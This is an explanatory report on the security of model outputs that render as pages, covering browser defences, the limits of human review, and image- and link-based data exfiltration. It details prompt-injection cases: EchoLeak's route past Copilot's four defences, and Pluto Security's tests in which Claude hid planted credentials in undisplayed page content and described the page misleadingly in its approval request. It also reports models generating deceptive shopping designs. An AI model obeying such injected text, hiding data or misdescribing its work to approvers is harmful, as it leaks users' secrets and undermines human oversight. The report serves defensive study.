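# Model outputs that render or run: human review, attacks and defences for generated HTML, scripts, SVG and widgets

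## How a model's answer becomes a running page

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text a small piece at a time. In the assistants' first years, people mostly read their output as text. Since 2024, chat applications have turned more and more of it into web pages, charts, forms and small apps that work inside the conversation. Rendered output is model output that software turns into a page, picture or control instead of showing its characters as written.

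Turning a model's answer into a running page matters for security because a web page is partly a program. Like plain text, a page can mislead its reader, but it can also contact a server, change after the reader has checked it, or pass on what the reader types. Anyone who influences the model's answer therefore gains some influence over what the reader's browser does. The defences come mostly from earlier work on keeping websites from harming one another and their visitors.

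### From plain text to working interfaces

When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, the model returned plain text. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, introduced a mass audience to answers formatted in markdown. In this shorthand, which John Gruber published in 2004, asterisks mark bold type and rows of backticks set off blocks of code. Markdown can also include links and images, so it is not completely inert.

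On 20 June 2024, Anthropic introduced Artifacts, which could display whole pages. Fortune (2024) covered it the same day as part of the company's pitch to business customers. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) describes a dedicated window beside the conversation where users can see and edit code, documents and website designs. "Artifact" has since become a generic term for a self-contained page or small app written by a model and shown beside or inside a chat, though other vendors say "canvas" or "HTML preview".

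OpenAI followed on 25 January 2025, when canvas, a shared editor inside ChatGPT, began to render HTML and React (a JavaScript toolkit for building interfaces). In *OpenAI Canvas gets a huge upgrade*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) saw this as putting canvas in direct competition with Artifacts. Users no longer had to download code and run it to see how it looked, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT gets a major Canvas upgrade*. This also removed a step at which a person decided to run the code.

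The next development was the widget, an interactive panel inside a chat. A third-party app or the model supplies the panel, which can exchange messages with the chat. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to apps with such panels on 6 October 2025 (*Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK*, 2025) and added sidebar views, file editors and forms on 29 September 2026 (*ChatGPT release notes*).

Meanwhile, models had begun to build interfaces without being asked. Google introduced a "generative interface" with Gemini 3 in November 2025. On 12 March 2026, Claude began to place charts and diagrams directly in its replies. According to Anthropic's *Claude now creates interactive charts, diagrams and visualizations* (2026), the feature is on by default and Claude decides when a visual would help. These visuals change or disappear as the conversation moves on. MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude Can Now Create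 Interactive Visuals Directly in Conversations* (2026) notes that they are made of HTML and SVG, a format that describes a drawing in text, rather than generated images. ChatGPT added a similar feature, Intelligent UI, on 7 October 2026. It also picks the format automatically, and its calculators, bill splitters and games began reaching free accounts the next day.

Vendors have a good reason to turn answers into running pages, because people like the results. In *Generative UI*, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) had a Google model answer each of about ninety prompts with a complete web page. Human raters preferred the page to a markdown answer 82.8% of the time. They preferred pages by hired web developers to the model's pages in half of comparisons, and the model's pages in 35.3%. The raters saw finished pages, so their preferences did not reflect the minute or two each of the model's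 pages took to generate.

The products differ in how much freedom they give the model. In the Google system, the model writes the whole page and the browser shows it "as-is". Wheatley (2026) reports in *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive* that Intelligent UI draws on a library of components. A model that can only fill in a ready-made chart has far fewer ways to cause harm than one that can write any code.

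### One request, from text to page

A shop manager might upload a spreadsheet and type "make me a sales dashboard". This is an ordinary request. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, a ChatGPT plugin has built interactive dashboards from connected business data since 10 September 2026.

The model answers with a string of characters. A sentence of explanation comes first, then HTML, the markup that lays out headings, tables and buttons. Styling rules set the colours and fonts, and JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, redraws the chart when the manager picks another month. The answer also contains web addresses, perhaps for a charting library or a logo. Nothing has run in the manager's browser yet, and the answer would be harmless if pasted into a text file.

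The string next goes to the parser, the part of the chat application that reads it for structure. The parser turns the markdown into formatted prose and finds where the code block starts and ends. This step is fragile. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of boundary errors in markdown, ran thousands of model replies through four common renderers. When the model had closed a block too early, 93.7% of the replies were visibly corrupted. Corruption included literal text leaking into the document and document structure disappearing into a code block. Even among replies with no boundary error, 12.1% showed some corruption. None of these tests involved an attack. The parser relies on a few punctuation marks, also written by the model, to tell characters it should display from markup it should act on.

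The application then displays the dashboard in its own page, the host page, which also holds the manager's signed-in session. If the application inserted the model's HTML directly into the host page, the dashboard's code could use that session. Developers therefore clean the markup first, isolate it from the host page, or do both.

The browser now reads the HTML and builds the page, making its first fetches as it goes. When it reaches the address of a logo, it requests the picture from whatever server the address names. It fetches fonts, style sheets and code libraries the same way. These requests need no click, and their addresses can carry data out. The first code runs when the browser reaches a script, whether the model wrote it or the page fetched it from elsewhere. The script can then rewrite the page, send more requests and run more code when the manager clicks, for example to choose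 a month. Submitting a form sends whatever the manager typed to the address written in the form.

According to OpenAI's help page *What is the canvas feature in ChatGPT*, rendering can cause outside network requests, and some previews finish loading only if the user's browser can fetch external packages. OpenAI says these requests can be as simple as loading an image or as dangerous as sending a third party information the user has shared with ChatGPT. ChatGPT asks the user to confirm contact with third parties that OpenAI does not know. In enterprise workspaces, code execution is on and network access is off by default, and administrators can change either setting.

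Some of what appears on the screen may never pass through the model. In the system that Leviathan and colleagues built, a server supplies search results and generated images, and it can send these straight to the browser to save time. When it does, even a complete record of the model's text will omit part of the page's content.

### The rules browsers already have

Browsers use a page's origin to decide which other pages may read its data. *Same Origin Policy*, from W3C, the web's main standards body, defines an origin as the scheme, host and port of a page's address. The encrypted (https) and unencrypted (http) versions of a shop's page therefore have different origins, even though the shop's name is the same in both addresses.

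The same-origin rule keeps pages from different origins apart. *Same-Origin Policy*, a chapter in CS 161's computer security textbook, gives the example of a person with Gmail open in one tab and a malicious site in another. The rule stops the malicious site from reading the mail. A page may still show images and run scripts from other origins, as Google's developer guide web.dev explains, but its scripts may not read the data inside those images. In practice, the rule restricts reading data from other origins more tightly than sending data to them. A script from another company runs with the authority of the page that loads it.

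An iframe is a page embedded inside another page, such as the map on a restaurant's website. A sandbox is an environment that restricts what untrusted code can reach, and in a browser it is usually an iframe with reduced permissions. According to *Prismata* (2026), online advertising platforms such as Google AdSense confine advertisements to restricted frames so that an advertisement on a newspaper's site cannot freely interfere with the article beside it.

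A content security policy (CSP) is a list of rules sent with a page that limits which sources the browser may load from or connect to. A bank might use an allowlist, which names the permitted sources and blocks all others, to accept scripts only from its own servers. *EchoLeak* (2025) recommends using a CSP to stop the browser from making requests that a model's output would otherwise trigger. The paper analyses a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, that could have let an attacker extract private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Claude's artifacts run under both a CSP and a sandboxed iframe, as Willison describes.

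A sanitiser is code that removes or neutralises dangerous parts of markup before anyone sees it. For example, a recipe site might use one to keep bold type in comments but strip out scripts. Without a good sanitiser, a site can be open to cross-site scripting (XSS), a flaw that lets untrusted content run as script with a trusted site's privileges. A script in one visitor's comment could then act in the account of every signed-in user who opens the recipe.

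Indirect prompt injection is an attack on language models with no exact counterpart in the browser. An attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, such as an email or web page, and the model follows them. For example, someone asks an assistant to summarise the week's mail, and one message contains a line meant for the assistant. The attack works because the model receives its user's request and the stranger's email as one run of text and, as Willison argues, cannot take account of where each part came from. Cleaning the input helps less than it does on the recipe site, because a sanitiser can look for executable code, whereas any sentence might work as an instruction to a model. *Prismata* concludes that no filter can be provably secure without censoring everything.

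*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes how an attacker's text can become running code on a page. In ordinary cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker submits script to a website. Here the attacker supplies text to a model, the model produces markup in its reply, and the application displays the reply without making it safe, so the browser runs it as legitimate page content. The harm occurs only when the reply is rendered, so an application that showed it as plain characters would be safe from this particular flaw. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in their survey of web security, *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*. They argue that earlier research too often treated the model as the final target, when it is also a conduit through which old web flaws return. OWASP, the community project whose lists of web risks serve as an industry standard,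 categorises this failure as improper output handling.

### Who may have shaped the page

The manager who asked for the dashboard could be the attacker. People gain little by attacking their own browsers, but ChatGPT users can share a rendered canvas, and someone who makes a malicious page could collect whatever recipients type into it.

Outsiders whose text the model read have more to gain. Such an outsider may be a customer who filled in a field in the spreadsheet, or the owner of a web page that the model consulted. OpenAI acknowledges that pasted material and search results can feed into the code that ChatGPT writes for canvas. An outsider who exploited this could try to obtain the sales figures, the rest of the conversation, or anything the assistant can read in connected accounts. Most of the attacks that researchers have demonstrated on chat assistants aim at exfiltration, which means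 sending private data to someone who should not have it.

App developers contribute widgets, including those built to MCP Apps, a shared standard, and other programmers contribute the libraries that generated pages load. A dishonest developer could collect what users select or enter in a panel, and perhaps gain a way to influence the chat. Even an honest developer can ship a library that someone else has tampered with. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026), a proposal for separating trusted from untrusted scripts in browsers that work with AI agents, points out that a browser can detect that a site loaded a piece of code but cannot determine whether the site's owner trusts it.

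A model can also do damage without an attacker. In *Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge*, Ryskeldiev (2026) used a model to rebuild shop pages for easier use, and on one Amazon page the model dropped the link to an extended warranty. The fix combined an automatic comparison of meaning with code that restored missing product links. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) mentions a worse possibility, a generated form that submits its data to an unexpected address. These are mistakes, but a model pursuing an aim that conflicted with its user's could do deliberate harm by the same means as a human attacker.

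The browser keeps no record of these contributions. It assigns privileges by origin, so if the chat application inserts the output into the host page, the code runs with the chat provider's privileges. Serving the output from an isolated frame is much safer for the user's session, because the code then gets very few privileges. Inside the frame, though, the browser still treats the manager's request, the customer's text, the library and the model's own errors as coming from a single source.

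### A security model built for known authors

Browser security developed around sites whose owners write their own pages, or at least know which parts come from someone else. A newspaper can put its advertisements in a frame because it knows which parts of the page are advertisements. A model mixes its sources before it writes anything, so that distinction is lost. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) examines this problem in a related case, agents that operate a browser for their users. Once software has flattened a page into text for the model, an advertiser's words and the site's own checkout button look alike. If the agent then obeys instructions in that text, the same-origin rule becomes "effectively useless", a phrase the paper takes from the browser company Brave. A chat model that reads a spreadsheet and three websites before writing a dashboard is in much the same position, and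 putting its output in a frame cannot separate the sources again.

A site's developers can test an ordinary page before release and write a CSP that allows the sources they know it needs. They could not do this for the dashboard, because it did not exist until the manager asked for it. A strict CSP breaks some harmless pages, as with the canvas previews that never load, while a loose one leaves ways for data to get out. Ryskeldiev argues that designers of generated interfaces end up specifying policies rather than layouts. These policies cover which elements the model must keep, which it may rearrange, and what happens when generation fails. The same paper does not settle who is responsible for an interface that misdescribes a seller's goods.

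The comparison with advertising also fails because a generated page may need private data. A newspaper can show an advertisement without giving it readers' private letters, but a sales dashboard needs the sales figures, so unvetted code and sensitive data share the same frame. Isolating the frame still protects the manager's account and other tabs, but it doesn't protect the figures unless it also controls what data can leave.

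Finally, browsers have protections that depend on a person being behind each action. They block pop-ups until the user clicks, ask before a site turns on the camera, and show the site's origin in the address bar. *What It Is, Not What It Says* points out that such checks become less effective when an agent does the browsing. In a chat, the person is still there, but their actions and the address bar are weaker signals. The manager asked for a dashboard without asking for a connection to any particular server, and the address bar shows the chat provider's name no matter who influenced the panel below it.

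## What a person reviewing a generated page cannot see

A manager who reads a generated paragraph about last quarter's sales has read everything the model wrote, apart perhaps from a few invisible characters. If the model generates a dashboard instead, the manager sees only what the browser draws from a much longer text, and this depends on the moment, the size of the window and sometimes who has signed in. The manager can approve everything on the screen and still know little about what the page contains. This causes trouble even without an attacker.

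### A chart that disagrees with its data

Suppose the shop manager's dashboard shows total sales in large type at the top, a bar chart of monthly sales in the middle and a table at the bottom. The model calculated the total while generating the page and wrote it in as a fixed number. It also copied the monthly values into the chart's code, but swapped those for March and May. Only the table loads its data from the uploaded spreadsheet.

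All three parts look equally finished. To find the swapped months, the manager would have to compare the bars with the spreadsheet one by one. The fixed total is harder to notice because it is correct when the model writes it. It becomes wrong when the manager filters the page to a single branch, because the table changes and the total doesn't. A written report can also contain wrong numbers, but it has no hidden code that updates one number when the data changes and leaves another fixed.

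Wrong values are a common fault in generated charts. In *DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work on charts and dashboards, wrong data accounted for an average of 50.74% of the errors agents made when creating charts, and faults in the chart's structure for about 11%. The agents often found plausible column headings but matched them with the wrong values. These figures are shares of all errors, so they don't show how likely any one chart is to be wrong. They do suggest that a chart's data is wrong more often than its appearance, so a viewer who checks only whether it looks right can miss the more common fault.

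Professionals often check a model's output by looking for visible errors. Eight of the 18 data visualisation practitioners in *Vibe Analysis* (2026) said they did this, and one of them called it "the sniff test". Five spot-checked a few values, and five compared summary figures such as the minimum and maximum. Three went back to the raw data, and two read through the code. A sniff test would catch a month with negative sales, but neither it nor a check of the minimum and maximum would catch the values for March and May being swapped.

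### Formatting that goes wrong before the page appears

The display can also differ from the intended output because the chat application misreads the model's punctuation. *LatentMD*, whose markdown renderer tests are described in the previous section, also measured how often models produce such errors. Its 4,179 prompts mostly asked for documents containing code examples. In the main experiment, nine models gave 19,128 usable replies, of which 38.0% had the right kind of content but had broken boundaries between code and prose.

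That figure may not reflect ordinary use, because the benchmark is designed to provoke the error. A third of the main prompts told the model to wrap its entire reply in a code block, and boundaries broke in 95.5% of those replies. When prompts gave no instruction about wrapping, the rate of good content with broken boundaries was still 36.9%, but those prompts also asked for an unusual kind of document. The most realistic test used 248 requests from logs of real conversations, all for documents likely to contain code. Across sixteen models, boundaries broke in 1.97% of replies. The rate was 17.5% when a model chose to wrap its whole reply and 0.77% when it did not.

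Newer models do better mainly because they wrap their replies less often. Six of the seven models that *LatentMD* added in July 2026 still failed at least 96% of the time when told to wrap, and the seventh, Claude Sonnet 5, failed 34.7% of the time.

In one of the real requests, a user asked for a four-slide presentation as a markdown file, and Claude Opus 4.5 ended the file's code block too early. The rest of the file then appeared as formatted headings and bullet points. A reader might not notice, because the result still looked like a plausible presentation and no error message appeared, but a tool that extracted the file recovered only about half of the slides. *LatentMD* could detect the damage by comparing the display with the structure the model evidently intended, whereas someone looking at the screen has only the display.

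### Content that never reaches the screen

Ordinary web pages include text and code that the browser does not display, such as scripts, comments and descriptions for search engines. A reviewer who looks only at the rendered page will miss anything a model puts in these parts.

In August 2026, Pluto Security, an AI security company, tested whether an outsider could exploit this in Claude's artifacts. Its researchers planted fake credentials for an agent to find and gave it a task that involved following a software vendor's guide. The guide contained an indirect prompt injection, which told the agent to copy secrets from the user's computer into a part of the page that never displays. In 10 of 85 attempts, or about 12%, the agent copied the fake credentials there and published the page. Pluto also reports 145 runs of the same task but doesn't explain how the two totals relate. If the rate were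 calculated from all 145 runs, it would be about 7%.

The page could not send the credentials out itself, because the artifact frame's network rules block outside connections. The danger was that the user would share the normal-looking page without knowing it contained the credentials.

Several checks could have caught this, and the model's own judgment was the one that failed. Anthropic's server checks the form of each publishing request and determines who owns the page, and Pluto found no way for an agent to make a page public through that route. But the server does not inspect the page's content. When the researchers substituted a different page in transit, the server accepted and displayed it. The model has written rules against publishing pages that impersonate people, present invented records as genuine or collect passwords under false pretences. These rules protect the people who open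 a page, but none of them covers the author's own secrets.

Human approval added less protection than it appeared to. In Cowork, one of the Claude products that Pluto tested, a person must approve or cancel each artifact the model creates, but the model writes the description in the approval request. In one run, the model, which the attacker had just misled, described a page containing the planted credentials as a status page for core services and did not mention the credentials.

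Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks before publishing by default, but users can turn the prompt off. Under permissive settings, Pluto counted 28 artifacts published in one session without a prompt, while other tools in the session still required permission. The requests that reach Anthropic's server look the same whether or not a person approved them, so nobody could use them later to tell which pages had been checked.

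Pluto also found that the model usually followed its content rules and that stronger models followed them better, so it is reasonable to expect fewer failures over time. Pluto gives no figures for individual models, so the size of the improvement is unknown. When a model breaks a rule that exists only in its instructions, nothing records the violation. Pluto reports no fix by Anthropic. It recommends reading a page's content before publishing, especially the parts that do not display, and keeping agents away from credentials.

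### Behaviour that depends on the input, the time and the viewer

A reviewer who clicks through a page sees only how it behaves for those clicks, on that day, from that account. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) studied web apps that run normally and look right but do not do what the user asked. They had three AI coding systems build the same four apps, each in four stages, and compared the results with expectations they had written beforehand. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every app and from every system.

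Some failures appeared only with certain inputs. In one shopping app, a discount code stopped working when the cart held a limited-edition item. A reviewer who tried the code on an ordinary cart would have seen nothing wrong. Other failures appeared only later. All three systems built an image gallery that saved a user's favourites by their position on the page, so after a reload the saved favourites could point to different pictures. The study counts kinds of failure, not how often they occur, so the shop manager cannot use it to estimate how likely the dashboard is to have one.

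What a page shows can also depend on who opens it. Claude's artifacts can show live information from connected accounts, such as a calendar, and they use the viewer's account. When one of Pluto's testers opened an artifact without having connected a calendar, it displayed an option to connect one and showed nothing from the author's. This is good for privacy, but it means that the author has reviewed only one version of the page and can't see what colleagues will see.

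### Reading the source, looking at the picture or using the page

Hidden content and fixed totals are visible in the source, but the code is often too long to read, and many people who ask for pages cannot read code. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review of writing on "vibe coding", or building software by describing it to a model, finds that people who practise its strict form do little or no line-by-line review. They accept or reject the software mainly by watching what it does.

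There is no good measurement of how much people catch when they review a generated page from its source, from a screenshot or by using it. The nearest studies put models in the reviewer's place. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *WebDevJudge*, gave models 654 pairs of web pages and checked how often they chose the page that human experts had preferred. *WebVR* (2026) used 50 cases where five design experts had judged which page better matched a reference video. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, compared model reviewers that read code with ones that also operated the page, taking up to 30 actions each. They tested them on 6,858 pairs of websites that users had voted on, and on 412 requirements for browser games, most of which the games failed to meet.

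| Study and task | Source only | Picture only | Source and picture | Source and use of the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: agreement with experts, GPT-4.1 | 69.57% | 60.55% | 70.34% | not tested in this comparison |
| *WebVR*: agreement with experts, average over models | 76.70% | 79.30% (video) | highest of the three | not tested |
| Chi and colleagues: agreement with users, Gemini 3 Flash | 65.6% | not tested | 67.6% | 69.1% |
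| Chi and colleagues: broken game features identified | 63.0% | not tested | not tested | 71.1% |

The two studies disagree about whether source or picture is more useful, probably because their tasks differ. A single screenshot of a page's first view shows little about whether the buttons work. A video shows much more, particularly when the task is to judge whether the page looks and moves like another video. Combining source and picture beat either alone in both studies, though for GPT-4.1 the screenshot added less than one percentage point. Interacting with the page improved results further in most of Chi and colleagues' comparisons, but GPT 5.6 Luna predicted users' votes no better with interaction than with code alone.

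Reading only the source also makes reviewers too generous. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge from the code alone whether a page could do a particular thing. Across 502 of these checks, it recognised 90% of the features that worked, but only 72.1% of the features it passed worked. It could find code that looked relevant but could not tell whether that code worked. *WebVR* mentions that a reviewer given only code may even give high marks to a page that displays as a blank screen.

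In Li and colleagues' test, a model that operated the pages made the opposite mistake. It recognised only 70.3% of working features because it sometimes failed to navigate the page, though its approvals were more often correct (82.4%). Each reviewer was right 75.1% of the time overall. Human experts chose between pages better than any model, agreeing with the final labels in 84.56% of pairs, compared with 70.34% for the best model. Those models date from 2025, and stronger ones may have narrowed the gap. In Chi and colleagues' tests, identification of broken features improved from 65.2% with the weakest of three related models to 71.1% with the strongest.

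Automatic checks can work better when someone has specified exactly what the page should do. FlowCheck, a tool by Vir and colleagues, lets a user click on parts of an app and state how they should affect one another, for example that applying a discount must change the total. It then uses fixed rules to check the code against those statements. It found all 30 planted faults, while the best general model found 26 by reading the code. This test favoured FlowCheck because the planted faults broke rules that it could express. It could fully express and check just under half of the 23 failures in the earlier study.

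These studies measured which page people liked or whether a feature worked, and none tested for hidden content. The page in Pluto's trials could have done well on both measures with the credentials still in it.

### Pages that change after someone approves them

A reviewer approves only the version of the page they looked at. After that, the page most often changes because the user asks for another edit. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), which includes the experience of industry teams, reports that a single request to "fix this" can rewrite large parts of a program before reviewers have seen the previous version. The same teams found that early products that looked finished repeatedly failed basic security scans, which found problems such as passwords or keys written into the code.

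The changes can undo things the user never mentioned. In the apps Vir and colleagues studied, all three coding systems began with a rule that a speaker could occupy only one slot in a schedule. When a later request allowed several speakers in the same slot, all three systems dropped that rule. After a task board became a whiteboard, the cards in all three versions stopped showing whether a task was finished. In each case the interface kept working. The shop manager who asks for new colours would therefore need to recheck the sales figures, but has little reason to think of it.

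A page can also change without any new request. If the dashboard fetches a charting library each time it opens, the code that runs on Friday may differ from the code the manager approved on Monday. Live data changes too, which is usually the reason for having a dashboard. Saving a complete copy of the page, with its libraries and data, would preserve the reviewed version, but the copy would go out of date. Nobody has measured well how often approved pages later change in ways that matter.

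For *The Future of Visualization Dashboards in the Age of Generative AI*, Dhanoa, Dai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts in 14 countries who build dashboards for a living. Almost all expected dashboards to survive, with the people who build them spending more time specifying what they want and evaluating what a model produces. The experts also worried about the effort of validating and maintaining dashboards that are now so easy to create.

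### Manipulation in plain sight

Reviewers sometimes miss a problem even when everything relevant is on the screen. A deceptive design, or dark pattern, is an interface that steers users towards a choice that benefits the provider at their own expense. Examples include false countdowns and hard-to-cancel subscriptions.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, asked four models to write 15 common parts of a shopping site, such as search panels, carts and membership cancellation forms. They varied whether the instructions stressed business goals, users' interests or neither, and generated each combination six times. Four interaction designers labelled all 1,080 components by hand and found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of them and two or more in 30.6%. The most common kind used colour to push people towards one option or hid essential information.

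Compared with neutral instructions, those that stressed goals such as revenue raised the share of components with a deceptive design by 15.8 percentage points, while those that stressed usability lowered it by only 5.8 points. In a second study of 216 components, instructions that invoked human values worked best, better than directly telling the model to avoid deceptive designs.

Many of these deceptive designs are hard to spot because they leave something out. One generated cart gave shoppers no way to remove an item. A product list showed high ratings without the number of reviews. Nothing on the screen marks the omission, and nothing in the source does either, since the code for a cart without a remove button is valid. A reviewer has to think of the missing part unprompted. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often failed to recognise deceptive designs even when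 they knew such designs existed.

The rates come from trained designers who searched for these designs using a detailed list of types, so they show how common the designs were, not how many an ordinary reviewer would catch. They also apply to models from 2025 and to shopping sites, where human designers already use the same tricks widely. In an earlier, much smaller study that Chen and colleagues summarise, twenty participants used ChatGPT to make product overviews or checkout pages, and every page contained at least one deceptive design. Asking a model to remove such designs afterwards is only a partial solution. Chen and colleagues describe another study in which GPT-4o removed the code behind possible dark patterns in 45% of cases and sometimes added new ones.

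### When a page is easier to check than text

There is also a good argument for HTML, because a reviewer who gives up on a long document won't find its problems, even if the format hides nothing. In May 2026 Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, argued for asking models for HTML instead of markdown. *Using Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes one of his suggestions, a page for reviewing a proposed change to a program. The page would show the diff (the line-by-line record of what changed) with notes in the margin and colours for the severity of each problem. *The unreasonable effectiveness of HTML*, a gallery of twenty such pages, presents them as replacements for documents that people would otherwise skim. It also describes a diff as "spatial information" that markdown flattens.

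This is plausible, and some evidence fits it. Raters strongly preferred generated pages to markdown answers in the study by Leviathan and colleagues, described earlier. The experts in Dhanoa and colleagues' study saw interaction as part of how people explore and understand data, and the models in Chi and colleagues' study found more broken features when they could use a game as well as read its code. But people can prefer a page without finding more mistakes in it. The gallery offers examples but doesn't test the claim, and there is no good measurement of whether reviewers catch more errors with an annotated page than with a plain diff.

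The benefit also depends on what the reviewer is checking. A page that explains something else, such as a program or a contract, can direct the reader's attention to the right places, and the reader can still check the original. Willison asked GPT-5.5 for an interactive explanation of a deliberately obscure script that exploits a flaw in Linux. The page was "pretty good", but Willison wished the request had emphasised the exploit more and the Python code around it less. Someone who knew less about the subject might not have noticed that the emphasis was off.

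If the page is itself the thing under review, a clearer layout helps only with the visible part. Shihipar's code review page falls partly into each group. Its margin notes are the model's opinion, and the reviewer can check them against the diff beside them, provided the diff is complete. The diff is a sound basis for that check if the review software inserts it directly, but a model retyping it could leave out a changed line, and the page would look just as clear.

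## Images and links that send data out

A customer's comment in the shop manager's spreadsheet might actually be an instruction to the model. If the model follows it, the dashboard could include a picture whose web address contains last month's sales total. Browsers fetch pictures without waiting for a click, so the total reaches the server's log as soon as the dashboard appears, even if the server returns no picture.

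Images and links can send data out without a script or a browser flaw. Researchers first reported this attack in chat assistants in April 2023 and were still finding it in new products more than two years later.

A link can also carry data in its address. Microsoft (2025) explains that an image leaks data without any action by the user, whereas a link leaks it only if the user clicks. Security researchers call the first kind zero-click, meaning that the victim does nothing beyond ordinary use. Requiring a click gives modest protection, because a link's visible text need not show where it leads or what its address contains.

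Links can also send data without being clicked, because messaging apps such as Slack often fetch a linked page in advance to show a preview. PromptArmor, a security firm, warns that this can happen when an AI agent posts a message in such an app. Willison (2024) noted that developers can turn previews off for the messages their software posts to Slack.

### The same flaw in one product after another

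In early April 2023, ChatGPT displayed markdown images without checking where they came from, so an attacker could have the conversation sent out in an image's address. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported the flaw to OpenAI at that time. On 14 April, *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) drew attention to a public demonstration by Roman Samoilenko, in which text copied from a malicious web page brought hidden instructions into the chat. Rehberger recalls in his blog post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that OpenAI showed little interest in fixing the problem.

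OpenAI partly fixed this that December by having ChatGPT's web app check with an OpenAI server whether an image's address was safe before loading the image. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, the iPhone app did not yet make this check, and OpenAI did not disclose its criteria. Enough images still loaded from outside servers to leak data a few characters at a time. OpenAI tightened the check around August 2025.

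Microsoft moved faster with Bing Chat, its search assistant. A comment or advertisement on a web page could take over the assistant and make it send out the user's conversation and other text from the page. Rehberger reported the flaw on 8 April 2023 and heard on 15 June that Microsoft had fixed it. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* reports that Microsoft introduced a CSP that let the browser load images from only four Microsoft addresses. Anyone could inspect that rule in a browser, unlike OpenAI's check.

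In June 2024 the flaw surfaced in GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers. It could read both private source code and text from strangers, and it displayed images from any server. Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* (2024) reports that GitHub restricted images to trusted domains. The Vulners database entry *GitHub* adds that GitHub put warnings in front of links. Willison listed five earlier products with the same flaw: ChatGPT, Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM.

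Coding agents increased the risk because they can open files on the user's computer. Sourcegraph's coding agent, Amp, followed instructions hidden in a website or a source code comment, which could make it read a file of passwords and keys and put the contents into an image's address. Rehberger tested Amp with a demonstration made long before for something else, and it worked. Sourcegraph fixed the flaw soon after he reported it on 14 June 2025, but Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code* does not describe the change.

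Continue, an open-source assistant for the code editor VS Code, had the flaw too. The security firm VerSprite reported it on 20 August 2025, and the developers released a fix the next day. Continue now asks before it loads external images and restricts access to certain files, according to VerSprite's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Continue*. When the hidden instructions were in a local file, the leak needed no approval from the user. When they were on a web page, the user first had to let Continue fetch the page, but that approval did not cover sending out the contents of the user's files.

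By 2026 Willison had tagged 45 posts about exfiltration attacks, some of which use routes other than images and links. Willison says the attacks keep recurring because any chat interface becomes vulnerable if it handles both private and untrusted data and displays markdown images. Each of these is an ordinary feature that works correctly when tested alone, so a new team can easily recreate the flaw without writing obviously bad code.

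### How EchoLeak got past four defences

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which already had several defences against this kind of attack. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found it in January 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and Teams messages. Outsiders cannot query it, but in this attack an outsider emails an employee instructions that look like normal business. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. The case study *EchoLeak* and the finders' account, Ravia's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), describe how the defences then failed.

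Microsoft's filter for injected instructions failed first, letting the email through because the text read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Ravia adds that such filters are hard to train because good collections of real attacks are scarce.

Copilot also removed outside links from its answers, but Microsoft's code did not catch every markdown link style, so some links remained. An attacker who used only a link would still have needed the employee to click it.

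Images written in the overlooked styles also survived, and the browser would try to load them immediately. Microsoft's CSP blocked these requests at first because the attacker's server was not on the list of permitted image sources. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request. The browser contacted that service, as the policy allowed, and the service passed the data on.

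Copilot's references to its sources were the last safeguard, since they could have exposed the strange email. But the email included an instruction to leave it out of those references, and Copilot followed it. The employee would have seen, at most, what looked like a broken image.

The employee only had to use Copilot and did not need to click anything. Copilot retrieved the email and wrote the image address, the browser requested the image, and Teams forwarded the request. The attack depended on Copilot retrieving the email, but in Aim Labs' demonstration Copilot did so for questions on various topics. Ravia knew of no administrator setting or user behaviour that could have prevented the leak.

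Everything in Copilot's context was at risk, including the chat history and any files it had retrieved. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a Spanish vulnerability database entry, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft had begun to fix it by April 2025 and finished in May on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft disclosed the flaw on 11 June and said that no customers had been affected. According to the case study, Copilot now strips the overlooked link style and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages.

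Rehberger's 2023 demonstrations worked on ChatGPT and Bing Chat while the public was using both. The case study understates this work when it calls EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from an AI system in production and describes earlier attacks as largely theoretical. Ravia makes the narrower and more defensible claim that earlier attacks either required the user to point the assistant at malicious material or gave the attacker only limited data, whereas EchoLeak used an unsolicited email and could expose anything in the assistant's context.

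The case study also lists the measures expected to stop each step. In this table, a dash means the measure does not apply to that step.

| Measure | Outsider's text reaches private data | Evading the injection filter | Evading link removal | Automatic image loading | Relay through an allowed domain | Whole leak without a click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate outside text from the user's request | stops | stops | – | – | – | fails |
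| Use only internal sources by default | stops | – | stops | – | – | fails |
| Restrict output to permitted formats | stops | stops | stops | fails | – | fails |
| Permit or block listed addresses | – | – | stops | fails | stops | stops |
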